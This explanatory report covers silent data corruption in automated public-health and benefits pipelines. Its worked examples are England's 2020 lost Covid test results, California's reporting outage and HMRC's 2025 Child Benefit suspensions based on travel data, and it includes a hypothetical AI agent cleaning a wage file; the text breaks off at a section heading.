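# Silent data corruption in automated pipelines behind public-health and benefits decisions, and how AI agents doing data work should be checked

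## How data can go wrong without anyone noticing

A data pipeline is a series of automated steps that collects records, reshapes and combines them, and delivers them to a person or system that uses them to make decisions. Health agencies use pipelines to count infections and to produce call lists for contact tracers. Benefits agencies use them to work out who qualifies for a payment, how much to pay and when to stop. If records go missing or are changed by mistake, the pipeline often reports no error, and the first evidence of a fault may be a patient who never got an appointment or a family whose payments have stopped.

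### What a pipeline does

Engineers usually divide the work into extracting, transforming and loading (ETL). Extraction copies records from where they were first entered, such as a laboratory system, an employer's payroll or a claim form. Transformation puts the copies into a common shape, with one format for dates, one marker for blanks and no duplicate rows. Loading writes the result into the database that caseworkers and other programs use. Government agencies then use the database to make decisions about people, either through an official or by applying a written rule.

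These steps usually run repeatedly. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023), a study that tested a data-checking method on 2,000 of Microsoft's production pipelines, describes pipelines that run every hour or every day and use one another's output as input. A fault in one pipeline can recur with every run and spread to the pipelines that use its output. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), by the time anyone sees a symptom, it is usually several steps away from its cause.

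Each handover relies on a schema, which declares a dataset's fields, their types and their permitted values. Schema drift is a change in any of these that nobody announced to the receiving system. Microsoft's *Schema drift in mapping data flow* explains that drift does damage because the transforming code refers to the source's fields by name, while sources can add, remove or retype fields at any time. Some drift is easy to notice. In one example from *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), deleting a column that a later step still uses makes that step fail when it runs. In another, replacing the number 1 with the word "First" changes the column's type without anyone declaring it, and whether anything then breaks depends on what the next step does with the value.

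Pipelines also join tables by matching records on a shared field, such as an identity number. If a record has no match, the join either drops it or keeps it with blanks, depending on how the join was written. If an identity number occurs twice, the join can return both matches. The database doesn't report an error in any of these cases.

A program can finish without an error and still be wrong, because it stops only when it meets an instruction it cannot carry out or when a test that somebody wrote fails. A wage a hundred times too large passes through unless somebody wrote a test for it. SeattleDataGuy, a newsletter for data engineers, gives an example from practice. A source system stores types of leave as ID numbers, and the pipeline translates them using its own list. When someone adds a new type of leave to the source, the pipeline finds no translation, writes NULL (the marker for "no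 value") and reports success.

### A term from disks and processors

Silent data corruption is the loss, alteration or misreading of data that raises no error, so the output looks normal. The phrase first described faulty hardware. In *Silent Corruptions*, a 2007 talk from the physics laboratory CERN, Kelemen presented a program that wrote a known pattern to disk, read it back and raised an alert if the two differed. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues followed 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months and counted more than 400,000 blocks whose contents no longer matched their checksum, a short number computed from the contents when the system wrote them. They also knew of drives that had confirmed a write without making it. A checksum alone does not catch that fault, because the old contents are still in place and intact.

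Processors can also corrupt data silently. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files in a Facebook database to one core of one processor. When calculating the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, which is 156, that core returned 0 every time, though it correctly returned 142 for the power 52. The software used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated files with a result of 0 as empty and skipped them, and the machine's logs showed no errors. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one chip in every 1,000 can produce errors of this sort.

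From here on, "silent data corruption" covers faults in how people and programs handle data on computers that correctly follow their instructions. None of the public-sector failures described below required a faulty chip.

### Five kinds of corruption

Some records are lost before anyone can use them to make a decision. If a doctor's order for a scan goes astray, for example, nobody books the patient in. The VA Office of Inspector General (2022), which audits the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that a new health-record system had sent thousands of medical orders to an "unknown queue" without telling the doctors, and that patients were harmed. The US military's health-record system has a queue of the same name, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) explains that orders go there because of input errors,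 such as a missing treatment facility. The software therefore detects a problem, but this is little use if the alert goes somewhere the doctor doesn't look. Records can also be lost through truncation, when software cuts off whatever exceeds a size limit. Thousands of positive coronavirus tests dropped out of England's counts this way in 2020.

An altered value is in the right field but is incorrect. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), UK guidance from the Government Data Quality Hub, gives the example of a parent from the USA who enters a child's birthday, 8 September, as 09/08. A British school reads this as 9 August and admits the child, who is too young. A format check would miss the error because 9 August is also a valid date.

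Some records end up attached to the wrong person. When two immigrants' files merge, for example, one person's record can show the other's photograph or visa status. In *Immigration*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK Home Office minister Tom Pursglove (2024) put the number of immigration records with an identity problem at around 46,000, or roughly 0.02% of the database. A rate that low can look negligible on a dashboard even when it affects tens of thousands of people. Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* gave a figure of more than 76,000 people, some of whom could not prove their right to work, rent a home or get state-funded treatment.

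A record that was once correct can go out of date. For example, a claimant's form may sit in a backlog while the record still shows that nothing has arrived. Something like this seems to have happened in New Zealand in 2026. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Social Development had confirmed wrongly suspending payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork from a new law. The ministry's review counted 14,450 affected people, according to *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a statement from the Public Service Association, the trade union that represents ministry staff. Stale data can also hide a case that needs review. In an illustration from *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a transaction that should get a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62 because the data is old,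 and the lower score means nobody reviews it.

The meaning of a field or file can change while the structure of the data stays the same. Tu and colleagues describe a field in Google's search engine that held the age of a web document. The program supplying the data switched from days to hours, so the value for a 30-day-old page went from 30 to 720. The field kept its name and still held a number, so checking only the schema would not have caught the change.

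These five overlap only partly with the usual checklists. The Government Data Quality Hub uses six dimensions of quality: completeness, uniqueness, consistency, timeliness, validity and accuracy. Lost records are a failure of completeness, stale ones of timeliness, and altered ones of accuracy. Merged identities fit less well, because the framework defines uniqueness as one record per person, and a test for duplicates will not catch one record that holds two people. Change of meaning has no dimension of its own. *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, does include one, called semantics, and notes that existing frameworks cover it less often than accuracy or completeness.

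### Wrong rules and known defects

A correct record can still lead to a wrong decision if the rule is wrong. This happened in New Zealand under the same law and in the same months. The law required the ministry to check about 330,000 people a year and to suspend their assistance if they did not return a form in time. It had no clause protecting pensioners' Winter Energy Payment, so that stopped too, for 6,270 pensioners according to the Public Service Association's account of the review. Only a change to the rule could restore those payments, however accurate the ministry's records were. Wrong rules and wrong data are easy to confuse in practice because they look the same to the pensioner, and both can take a long time to reach anyone with the power to act. A staff member asked about the missing payments on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders did not learn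 the full extent until 13 August, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026).

People also confuse silent corruption with defects that officials know about and choose to live with. Pursglove told Parliament that the Home Office had "for some time been aware" of the merged identities. Once officials know about a defect, better detection matters less than who decided to keep using the data and whether they warned the people who rely on them. A defect known to one organisation can still be silent to the next. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, Oracle Cerner, which supplied the veterans' health-record system, had not told its users that the unknown queue existed. Living with known defects can also become routine. The foreword to the UK framework cites a 2019 parliamentary report as showing that "working around" poor data had become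 normal in government.

### A benefits agency as a worked example

A hypothetical agency pays an income-related benefit to 200,000 claimants, each with one claim. Every claimant declares monthly earnings. Employers send a monthly wage file that covers 180,000 of the claimants; the other 20,000 have no employer and declare no wages. An AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools such as code and databases to carry out a task over many steps, cleans the claims and the wage file, then joins them on the claimant's identity number. A rule then suspends payment on any claim where the declared earnings and the wage file disagree. This is data matching, which means comparing one organization's records of people with another's to find inconsistencies that may affect a decision.

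Take a claimant who earns £900 a month and has declared it honestly. Each kind of fault can stop that person's payment.

| Kind of fault | What happens to the data | What the rule compares |
|---|---|---|
| Lost record | The wage file arrives without its last 9,000 rows, and the agent enters zero for anyone it cannot find. | £900 declared, £0 in the file |
| Altered value | While cleaning the amounts the agent strips out decimal points, and 900.00 becomes 90000. | £900 declared, £90,000 in the file |
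| Wrong person | One row has no identity number. The agent matches it by name and date of birth, to the wrong one of two claimants who share both. | £900 declared, a stranger's £1,400 in the file |
| Out-of-date record | The agent picks up March's file in June. The claimant's hours, and the declaration, changed in April. | £900 declared, March's £1,200 in the file |
| Change of meaning | A payroll company starts to fill the "pay" field with earnings since the start of the tax year. | £900 declared, £1,800 in the file by the second month |

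In every row, the agent finishes its work and reports success. A silent error is a wrong result that an agent delivers with no sign of failure.

Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. Anyone who counts the rows will notice that there are 171,000 instead of 180,000, but the wage that went to the wrong claimant changes neither the number of rows nor the total pay. Even a careful comparison of the new file with the old one would miss the payroll company's change in the first month of the tax year, when the running total equals the month's pay. If the agency mixed up identities at the Home Office's rate of 0.02%, about 40 of its 200,000 claims would be affected, too few to noticeably change any total that a manager watches.

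Some errors also favour the claimant. If someone earns £900 but declares nothing, and the agent loses the wage record and enters zero, the file will match the declaration. The claimant has no reason to contact the agency, so an agency that relies only on complaints will get a biased view of its data quality.

### Why public decisions are exposed

The claimant on £900 a month could spot any of these faults immediately, but sees only a letter saying that payment has stopped. The official handling the case has two figures that disagree, recorded neither, and may be unable to tell which is wrong. The same problem arose when HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped families' Child Benefit based on travel records that another department held.

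Information about uncertainty also gets lost as data moves away from its source. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes frontline workers who have to interpret uncertain circumstances to fill in a client's record. Developers who later build predictive models on those records may forget or ignore those judgements. A worker's best guess can then reach the next user as a plain value in a column, with nothing to distinguish it from a checked fact.

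Errors are no easier to find after a decision has been made. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that an organisation can identify which past decisions rested on wrong data only if it knows the true outcomes and has independent evidence of where the data came from. When a benefit has been suspended, the claimant often has to supply the correct earnings for the month, and must first learn which figure to dispute.

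## Lost test results in public-health counts

In the autumn of 2020, thousands of positive coronavirus test results in England went missing between the laboratories and the officials who needed them. The people tested still got their results, but the contact tracers who were supposed to ask them whom they had met, and tell those contacts to isolate, did not receive their details in time. One group of researchers later linked the fault to more than 1,500 deaths, while another found no significant effect on deaths.

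### How the records went missing

Laboratories sent positive results to Public Health England (PHE), the agency that counted infections. PHE was understood to pull the results into Excel templates and then upload them to a central system, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Coronavirus cases data issues should never have happened*. The records then went to both the public dashboard of daily cases and NHS Test and Trace, the national contact-tracing service.

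From 25 September, some of the files were too big for this process. Staff identified the problem overnight on Friday 2 October, when 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). They had transferred all of these cases to the tracing system by 1 a.m. on Saturday. About three-quarters (11,968) had been due to appear in the figures on 30 September or later, so most were only a few days late. PHE then began splitting large files into smaller ones.

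Reaching the affected people took longer. On Monday 5 October, Health Secretary Matt Hancock told Parliament that contact tracers had worked 6,500 extra hours over the weekend and reached 51% of the cases (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, 2020). Three weeks later Harding (2020), who ran NHS Test and Trace, put the figure at 79% in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Tracers had sent a text, email or voicemail to 76% of the contacts those people named, and just over half of the contacts had confirmed.

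In a statement quoted by UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, PHE said that some files had exceeded the maximum size for loading into its central systems. It also told a news agency that an Excel file had "maxed out". Press reports added that PHE was using the old XLS format, which holds 65,536 rows, and that each file could take only about 1,400 cases, which implies roughly 47 rows per case. The government denied that an old format was the cause. A newer Excel file holds 1,048,576 rows, or about 22,000 cases at 47 rows each, so changing the format would have raised the limit without removing it.

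The accounts also differ on what happened to an oversized file. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, write that the file kept its first 65,536 rows and lost the rest. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, write that whole files failed to import. They also place the failure later in the pipeline, between the laboratory surveillance system and the contact-tracing system, whereas Hancock placed it between the laboratories and PHE.

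These differences affect which checks would work. Counting files would reveal a file that failed to import, but not one that arrived without its last rows. The simplest check that works in every version is to compare, each day, the number of positive results the laboratories sent with the number of new cases in the contact-tracing system. This basic form of reconciliation requires no knowledge of Excel's limits. PHE said that automated and manual checks already took place throughout the process, but evidently this comparison was not made in time.

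A test before launch could also have found the limit. Adam Leon Smith, a software-testing specialist at BCS, the British professional body for computing, told UKAuthority that the maximum volume of data was one of the first things testing should have identified. He added that Excel does not handle unexpected situations in a way that connected systems can detect. The government had already decided in July to upgrade PHE's system and awarded the contracts in August, but the old system was still running when the files exceeded its limit.

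The tracing service was new. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026, examines how the UK built and ran its test, trace and isolate services from January 2020 to June 2022. The report found that the country was unprepared to deliver a test and trace system when the pandemic began, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

### A flat line while infections rose

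On the dashboard, daily cases appeared to plateau in late September and then suddenly surge, which was a hint that something was wrong. In the seven days before the discovery, England reported between 3,277 and 5,599 new cases a day, with an average of 4,853, according to Fetzer and Graeber. The figure jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October as the missing cases came in. It then averaged 11,814 over the following week, more than twice the level before the discovery.

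The Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic* reported that 4,786 cases due on 2 October, the last day of the fault, were missing from that day's published total of 6,968. The total therefore left out about two-fifths of the cases it should have included.

A plateau in cases was believable at the time. The Office for National Statistics, which ran a separate survey of infections, had said the rate of increase might be slowing, although cases were still rising. But hospital admissions were at their highest since mid-June. Neither source was proof that the dashboard was wrong, but both were independent of the failed upload, so a mismatch with them was a good reason to count the records.

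Comparing two series from the same pipeline is less useful. Every test has a specimen date, when someone took the swab, and a reporting date, when the result entered the published figures. John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do and don't tell* gave seven-day averages for 1 October of 8,688 cases by specimen date and 6,260 by reporting date. The higher figure includes the missing cases, which officials added afterwards, so staff could not have seen this gap on 1 October, when both series lacked those cases. The gap had also been growing during September, so staff could easily have attributed a wider one to slow processing.

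A more precise measure has the same problem, because it depends on the final count for each day, which nobody had at the time. Fetzer and Graeber found that 94% to 96% of positive results normally entered the figures within five days of the swab, but during the fault roughly 60% did.

Hancock told Parliament that the missing cases had not substantially changed the government's assessment of the epidemic or the basis for the previous week's decisions about local restrictions. He also told MPs that the cases were "essentially evenly spread", according to the City A.M. article *Matt Hancock*. An evenly spread loss distorts comparisons between towns less than it distorts a national total, but it is also harder to notice because no town's figures look odd beside its neighbours'.

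### Two estimates of the harm

Fetzer and Graeber, two economists, treated the fault as a natural experiment. By chance, they argued, some places lost more records than others, so a comparison between places could show what late contact tracing does to an epidemic. PHE had not published the number of missing cases by area. They inferred it for each of England's 315 local authority districts from old versions of the public data:

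late referrals = final number of positive tests − number known on 2 October, added up over specimen dates from 20 to 27 September

This gave 7,242 late referrals, fewer than half the official total. They chose early specimen dates because almost all of those results should already have been in the figures by 2 October, and because the longest delays were likely to do the most harm.

They then compared the change in cases between districts with many late referrals per head and districts with few, allowing for how far the epidemic had already progressed in each. In a stricter version, they paired districts with similar epidemics, such as Adur, which had 6.3 late referrals per 100,000 people, and Watford, which had 3.44. In the main analysis, each late referral was associated with 0.6 extra cases a day, or about 25 over six weeks. Multiplied by 7,242, that is roughly 184,000 infections. Their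 most cautious estimate was 126,836.

In the version of the study published in a journal in 2021, timely contact tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than late tracing, according to the abstract in Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary*.

Findlater and colleagues had the list of affected records, which the economists lacked. They matched the records to the contact-tracing database and, after cleaning the data, followed 15,285 people whose cases had arrived late. They compared these people with 43,742 others who had also tested positive at community sites in the same period. They then looked at each person's contacts, and at the contacts of any contact who became infected.

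They expected to find harm in that second step. Someone who tests positive has probably already infected a few people by the time the result arrives, and in this case the people who tested positive knew to isolate anyway. But those they had infected might not know about the exposure and could go on meeting others.

Contact tracing took a median of six days from the test in the late group and three in the comparison group. Among second-step contacts outside the household, 7.9% caught the virus in the late group and 5.9% in the comparison group. The odds of infection were 1.36 times as high in the late group (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.69). The researchers found no such increase within households.

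| | Fetzer and Graeber | Findlater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Districts with more or fewer late referrals per head | 15,285 late cases and 43,742 other cases |
| Source for the late cases | Gaps in published counts | Official list of affected records |
| Infections | 126,836 to 185,188 extra | 7.9% against 5.9% of second-step contacts outside the household |
| Hospital admissions | Not a main outcome | 3.4% against 3.2% of second-step contacts |
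| Deaths | 1,521 to 2,049 extra | 0 of 6,045 second-step contacts, against 3 of 21,201, within 28 days |

The two studies also start from slightly different totals. Fetzer and Graeber use PHE's figure of 15,841 missing cases. Findlater and colleagues give 15,861 and cite PHE's announcement, which gives the lower number. They counted records on a list supplied by PHE's successor, the UK Health Security Agency. The list may have changed after the announcement, but neither source explains the extra 20 cases. The difference is about 0.1%, too small to account for the disagreement about deaths.

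### Why the estimates disagree

A rough calculation shows how much the studies differ. Applying the differences that Findlater and colleagues found outside households to the number of contacts in the late group gives about 60 extra infections at the first step and 30 at the second. Together, that is one extra infection for every 170 late cases. The calculation excludes households, where first-step contacts in the late group did slightly better.

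The district comparison needs far more. If each infected person infects 1.3 others about five days later, one extra infection at the start grows to a total of about 24 over eight rounds, or roughly six weeks. So an estimate of 25 infections per late referral is arithmetically possible, but only if nearly every late referral caused an extra infection almost immediately. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2021), a review from the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study's design but raised a similar objection. Because each case had only about three contacts outside the household, the result might imply implausibly high rates of infection and of successful tracing. Findlater and colleagues later found that people named even fewer contacts, an average of 0.8 in the late group.

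Part of the gap could come from infections that the study of individuals could not detect. It counted only the contacts people named, and about a fifth of the late cases never completed contact tracing. It could easily miss one person infecting dozens of strangers at a crowded event. It also stopped at the second step, while the district figures included everyone who tested positive over six weeks.

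The fault may have harmed the comparison group too. Fetzer and Graeber found that before the fault, tracers took no more than 24 hours to reach over 80% of the contacts they eventually found. That share fell to just over 60% around the time the fault was discovered and stayed low for three weeks. If thousands of late cases overloaded the service and slowed tracing for everyone, comparing late cases with others from the same week would hide that harm. To test whether slow tracing in the comparison group mattered, Findlater and colleagues repeated the analysis with that group limited to people whose contacts tracers had reached within three days. They still found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

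The district comparison has a different weakness. If every district lost the same share of its records, the districts with the most infections would lose the most records. A district where the epidemic happened to grow quickly in late September would then show many late referrals followed by many cases, even if late tracing had caused none of those cases. This is a serious concern because Hancock said the missing cases were evenly spread.

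Fetzer and Graeber did much to rule this out. They paired similar districts, and they got similar results when they used the share of cases that went missing instead of the number, though they warn that the share is unreliable where cases are few. They also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to dates before and after the fault, and only the affected dates strongly predicted later growth. A standing difference between districts would not easily explain that pattern, but a local surge that began in the same week could.

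More testing may also explain some of the extra cases. Each late referral was associated with 2.7 additional tests a day in the district, and more tests find infections that would otherwise go uncounted. But testing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the share of tests that were positive also rose.

The dates are also disputed. Findlater and colleagues object that the economists defined the affected cases by specimen dates from 20 to 27 September, although the fault ran from 25 September to 2 October. The economists had read the official dates as reporting dates, and PHE's statement supports that reading, since it refers to cases that "should have been reported" on certain days. But a note on the government's dashboard, quoted by the Strathspey Herald, called the same dates specimen dates, so the official account was unclear about which kind of date it meant.

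On balance, the evidence from individuals is the better guide to the size of the harm, because it follows the people whose records were late. It supports some extra spread outside households but not a figure of 1,500 deaths, and Fetzer and Graeber advised against taking the size of their estimates at face value. But this evidence can't rule out deaths caused by the fault. With no deaths in one group and three in the other, the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from almost zero to nearly ten times those of the comparison group. The finding on hospital admissions is much firmer, since it rests on 206 admissions in the late group and 687 in the other.

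There are also ordinary reasons the harm may have been small. People knew their own results and could warn friends without waiting for a tracer. Most of the contacts they named lived with them, and isolating at home does little to protect the rest of the household. Contact tracing was slow even when the data arrived on time. Findlater and colleagues suggest that large-scale tracing may have had only a limited effect on transmission at that point, in which case losing a few days of it would have done less harm than the service's planners would have expected. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, rated the evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. Twelve modelling studies reported a modest benefit, but the one natural experiment it included, which it rated high quality, did not.

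The fault was still unacceptable. PHE could not have known in September how much a late record would matter, and the import would have failed in the same way even if tracing had been fast and the disease more deadly.

### California's backlog and expired certificate

California's disease-reporting system had already failed in a different way in July and August 2020. A server outage left a backlog of unprocessed laboratory records. Separately, an expired certificate stopped results from arriving from a large commercial laboratory. A certificate is a digital file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another. Once it expires, the other computer normally refuses the connection.

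The two faults leave different traces. In a backlog, the records have arrived but are waiting to be processed, so the queue grows and its oldest record gets older each day. The simplest check is to raise an alarm when that record is more than a day or two old. The published count is a poor indicator because it may fall only slightly if the system is still processing some of the new results.

An expired certificate cuts off one laboratory while the others keep reporting. In the statewide total, this can look like a quiet week, especially if the laboratory handles a modest share of the tests. In a table with one row per laboratory, the missing results appear as a zero where there are usually thousands. The simplest check is a list of the laboratories that should report each day, with an alarm for any that send nothing. A reminder to renew the certificate would prevent this fault, but the list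 would also catch others, such as a changed password or a broken cable.

Neither alarm would necessarily have gone off in England, because Excel could have cut off the extra rows while every laboratory kept sending files and none of the missing cases were waiting in a queue. To notice the loss, someone had to compare the number of cases sent with the number received.

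## Wrong data in benefits decisions

The main fault in England's virus counts was missing rows. Benefits agencies have more often gone wrong because officials or programs misinterpreted complete files. In the best-documented recent case, Britain's HMRC suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 families in the autumn of 2025 after travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of those families were still entitled to it.

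### A record of plans to fly

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and they must normally live in the UK to qualify. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024-25 through fraud and error of all kinds, or 2% of its spending on the benefit.

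HMRC used Advance Passenger Information, which transport operators collect before a journey and send to the Home Office, to find families who had left the UK. It lists people who plan to travel, so someone who cancels or misses a flight can still appear in it. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its data on arrivals. HMRC therefore inferred that people were still abroad when it found a record of a flight out but none of a flight back.

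That inference fails in some everyday situations that look like emigration in the data. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one case in which a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, routes the matching did not cover. People in Northern Ireland could fly out from Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the land border.

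The Home Office told HMRC that the travel data could only be a starting point for enquiries. HMRC agreed and built extra checks into a pilot.

### A pilot with an employment check

For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as a death or an enquiry already under way. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They found evidence of a continuing UK job for 527 people, or 12% of the 4,262, and did not pursue them.

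HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and suspended their payments immediately. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. It projected that continuing the scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent; the government usually expects at least £3.

The same result means that, even with the employment check in place, 1,411 families, or 39% of those who lost their payments in the pilot, were entitled to them. HMRC had expected some eligible people to be affected and thought they would face a "small additional administrational burden", but these families also lost income when their payments stopped.

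### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC deliberately changed two parts of the process. In May 2025, a workshop of operations, policy and analytical staff decided to move the employment check from the start of an enquiry to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them because it takes some skill to tell a real UK job from, say, an occupational pension. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that HMRC removed the check to "streamline the process". That is compatible with the staffing explanation, but the National Audit Office reports that HMRC itself named staffing as the main reason.

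HMRC also replaced the form for people who had travelled to most European countries. The new form had 73 questions instead of 14, partly to establish whether claimants had rights under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. HMRC did not test the longer form and could not say how many people received it, though it believes most did.

No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk of either change. The cross-government board that approved the wider use of the data did not hear about the changes beforehand. Its remit was data sharing between departments, and HMRC regarded the employment check as an internal matter.

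The third change was an accident. In the pilot, the Home Office had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun.

### Why nobody noticed the longer window

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had missed the change because the Home Office matched about the same proportion of claimants as in the pilot. A sudden jump or fall in the match rate would have been a sign of trouble, but the rate measures only how many people match, so it can stay the same even when the file holds a different group of people.

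The meaning of a match also changed. In the pilot, it meant that someone might have been abroad for a long period in the past year, but in the rollout it could mean that they had apparently not returned from a trip four years earlier. Some claims were for children born after the supposed absence. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes letters about holidays taken up to three years earlier. A schema check would have missed this change, as it would have missed Google's switch from days to hours.

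A longer window also increases the chance that a missing record will cause harm. Suppose that each year 1% of claimants take a trip whose return is missing from the data. If these trips are independent, about 4.9% of claimants (1 − 0.99⁵) will have at least one over five years. That should have raised the match rate, but it stayed level, and the National Audit Office does not explain why. Some other difference between the two groups of claimants may have offset the increase.

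The simplest check would have been to look up the earliest departure date in the file. In a 12-month file, no absence should have started much more than a year before, so a file with departures from 2021 would have failed, whatever its match rate. The data-sharing agreement permitted the longer period, so checking the file against it would not have exposed the problem. A data contract, which states in writing what the supplier promises and what the receiver will reject, could have set the limit at 12 months and made the check automatic.

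The accident also made the staffing decision matter more. An employment check would clear someone who has an old unmatched flight but has worked in Britain ever since. HMRC removed that check just as the longer window made it more useful.

HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC was working with the Home Office on proposals that include extending the window (Marks, 2026). This time, HMRC plans to exclude absences from before the family's claim and to avoid investigating people twice for the same trip. Five years may therefore be reasonable if the checks are designed for it, but in 2025 HMRC had checks designed for one year and had just removed the most useful one.

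### From the first letters to the pause

HMRC started the rollout slowly, with 200 to 400 new enquiries in most weeks of August and early September 2025, then increased the pace from mid-September. By then it had about 2,000 cases to learn from. A simplified employment check that it ran later cleared 22% of all the families in the rollout. At that rate, the check would have cleared roughly 440 of the first 2,000, enough to show that something was wrong before HMRC expanded the rollout.

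Phone calls were the first clear signal, but they were hard to interpret. HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the useful figure was calls as a share of active enquiries. In the National Audit Office's analysis, that share was 4% in mid-September and 13% two weeks later. But it had already reached 10% in one week of August, when there were few cases. Complaints about Child Benefit in general did not rise.

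HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. By then, journalists and MPs were also raising cases. Yet in the two weeks beginning 13 October it opened about 9,800 new enquiries, roughly two-fifths of the total. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

Even then, officials did not think the data exchange had failed. An internal report to the Cabinet Office in mid-November, which The Detail obtained, described the exchange as working "as expected and agreed" and predicted that 64% of cases would prove ineligible. That description was true in the narrow sense that the Home Office had sent what the agreement allowed. The 64% prediction came from the pilot and was far too high.

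### Northern Ireland

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible, according to Marks. Across the whole rollout, about 60% were eligible. The gap in the data for journeys through Ireland was already documented, but HMRC did not act on it.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to MPs that the pilot had been too small to reveal the problem. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports his estimate that it had probably covered only 140 cases in Northern Ireland. This is a weak excuse, because about 126 of those 140 people would have been eligible at the rollout's rate, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate. A difference that large would stand out even in a small sample if somebody split the results by region. The share of eligible people may have been lower in the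 pilot's Northern Ireland cases than in the rollout's, but HMRC seems not to have checked.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts range from "over 8,000" to more than 17,000. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes.

| Date of count | Eligible families | Given by | What explains the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | Tomlinson | Interim count, which HMRC later cut to about 10,800 |
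| 31 December 2025 | 17,048 | Dunton | Interim count of resumed payments; HMRC's later figure for eligible families is about 12,800 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | Beyond the Vote | HMRC's statisticians had corrected the data |
| April 2026 | 8,829 | National Audit Office | Leaves out 5,327 families whom the employment check cleared |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | National Audit Office | Includes those 5,327 families |
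| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | Marks | Nearly all cases closed |

The low figure comes from a press notice in which the National Audit Office wrote that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. The notice does not show the calculation, but the figure is consistent with the 8,829 families in the full report whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared later by looking up their employment. HMRC had suspended those families' payments too, so any count of people who wrongly lost payments should include them.

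The high figure came from a mistake in HMRC's records. The November count appeared in a written answer by Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, and the December count in evidence to MPs the next month. HMRC then asked its statisticians to check the data. They found that staff had included cases that had gone through an initial risk assessment but never became enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to the committee. Marks's revised figures are about 4,200 lower than the originals for both November and December. The matching gaps suggest that a single block of cases was wrongly included in the count, although HMRC has not published a breakdown.

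After misreading another department's data, the department miscounted the people affected. It also had to correct its number for Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800. Matching the case numbers in the report to the list of opened enquiries would have caught the extra cases.

The best available estimate is that about 14,400 families, or roughly 60% of those in the rollout, were eligible. That figure may include some who did not live in the UK, because HMRC let people confirm their residence by phone without documents. It may also leave out some eligible families, because HMRC ended payments when people did not reply. By July, reconsiderations had cut the number of families judged ineligible from 9,600 to 9,300.

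At the end of November 2025, HMRC had found only 8% of its closed cases ineligible, even on the corrected figures. By the end of February, that share had risen to 41%. Eligible families replied quickly because they wanted their money back, while HMRC had to wait before it could decide about families who did not reply. Critics who cited the early figures therefore overstated the failure, just as HMRC had overstated its success by relying on the pilot.

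### What the comparison with the pilot can tell

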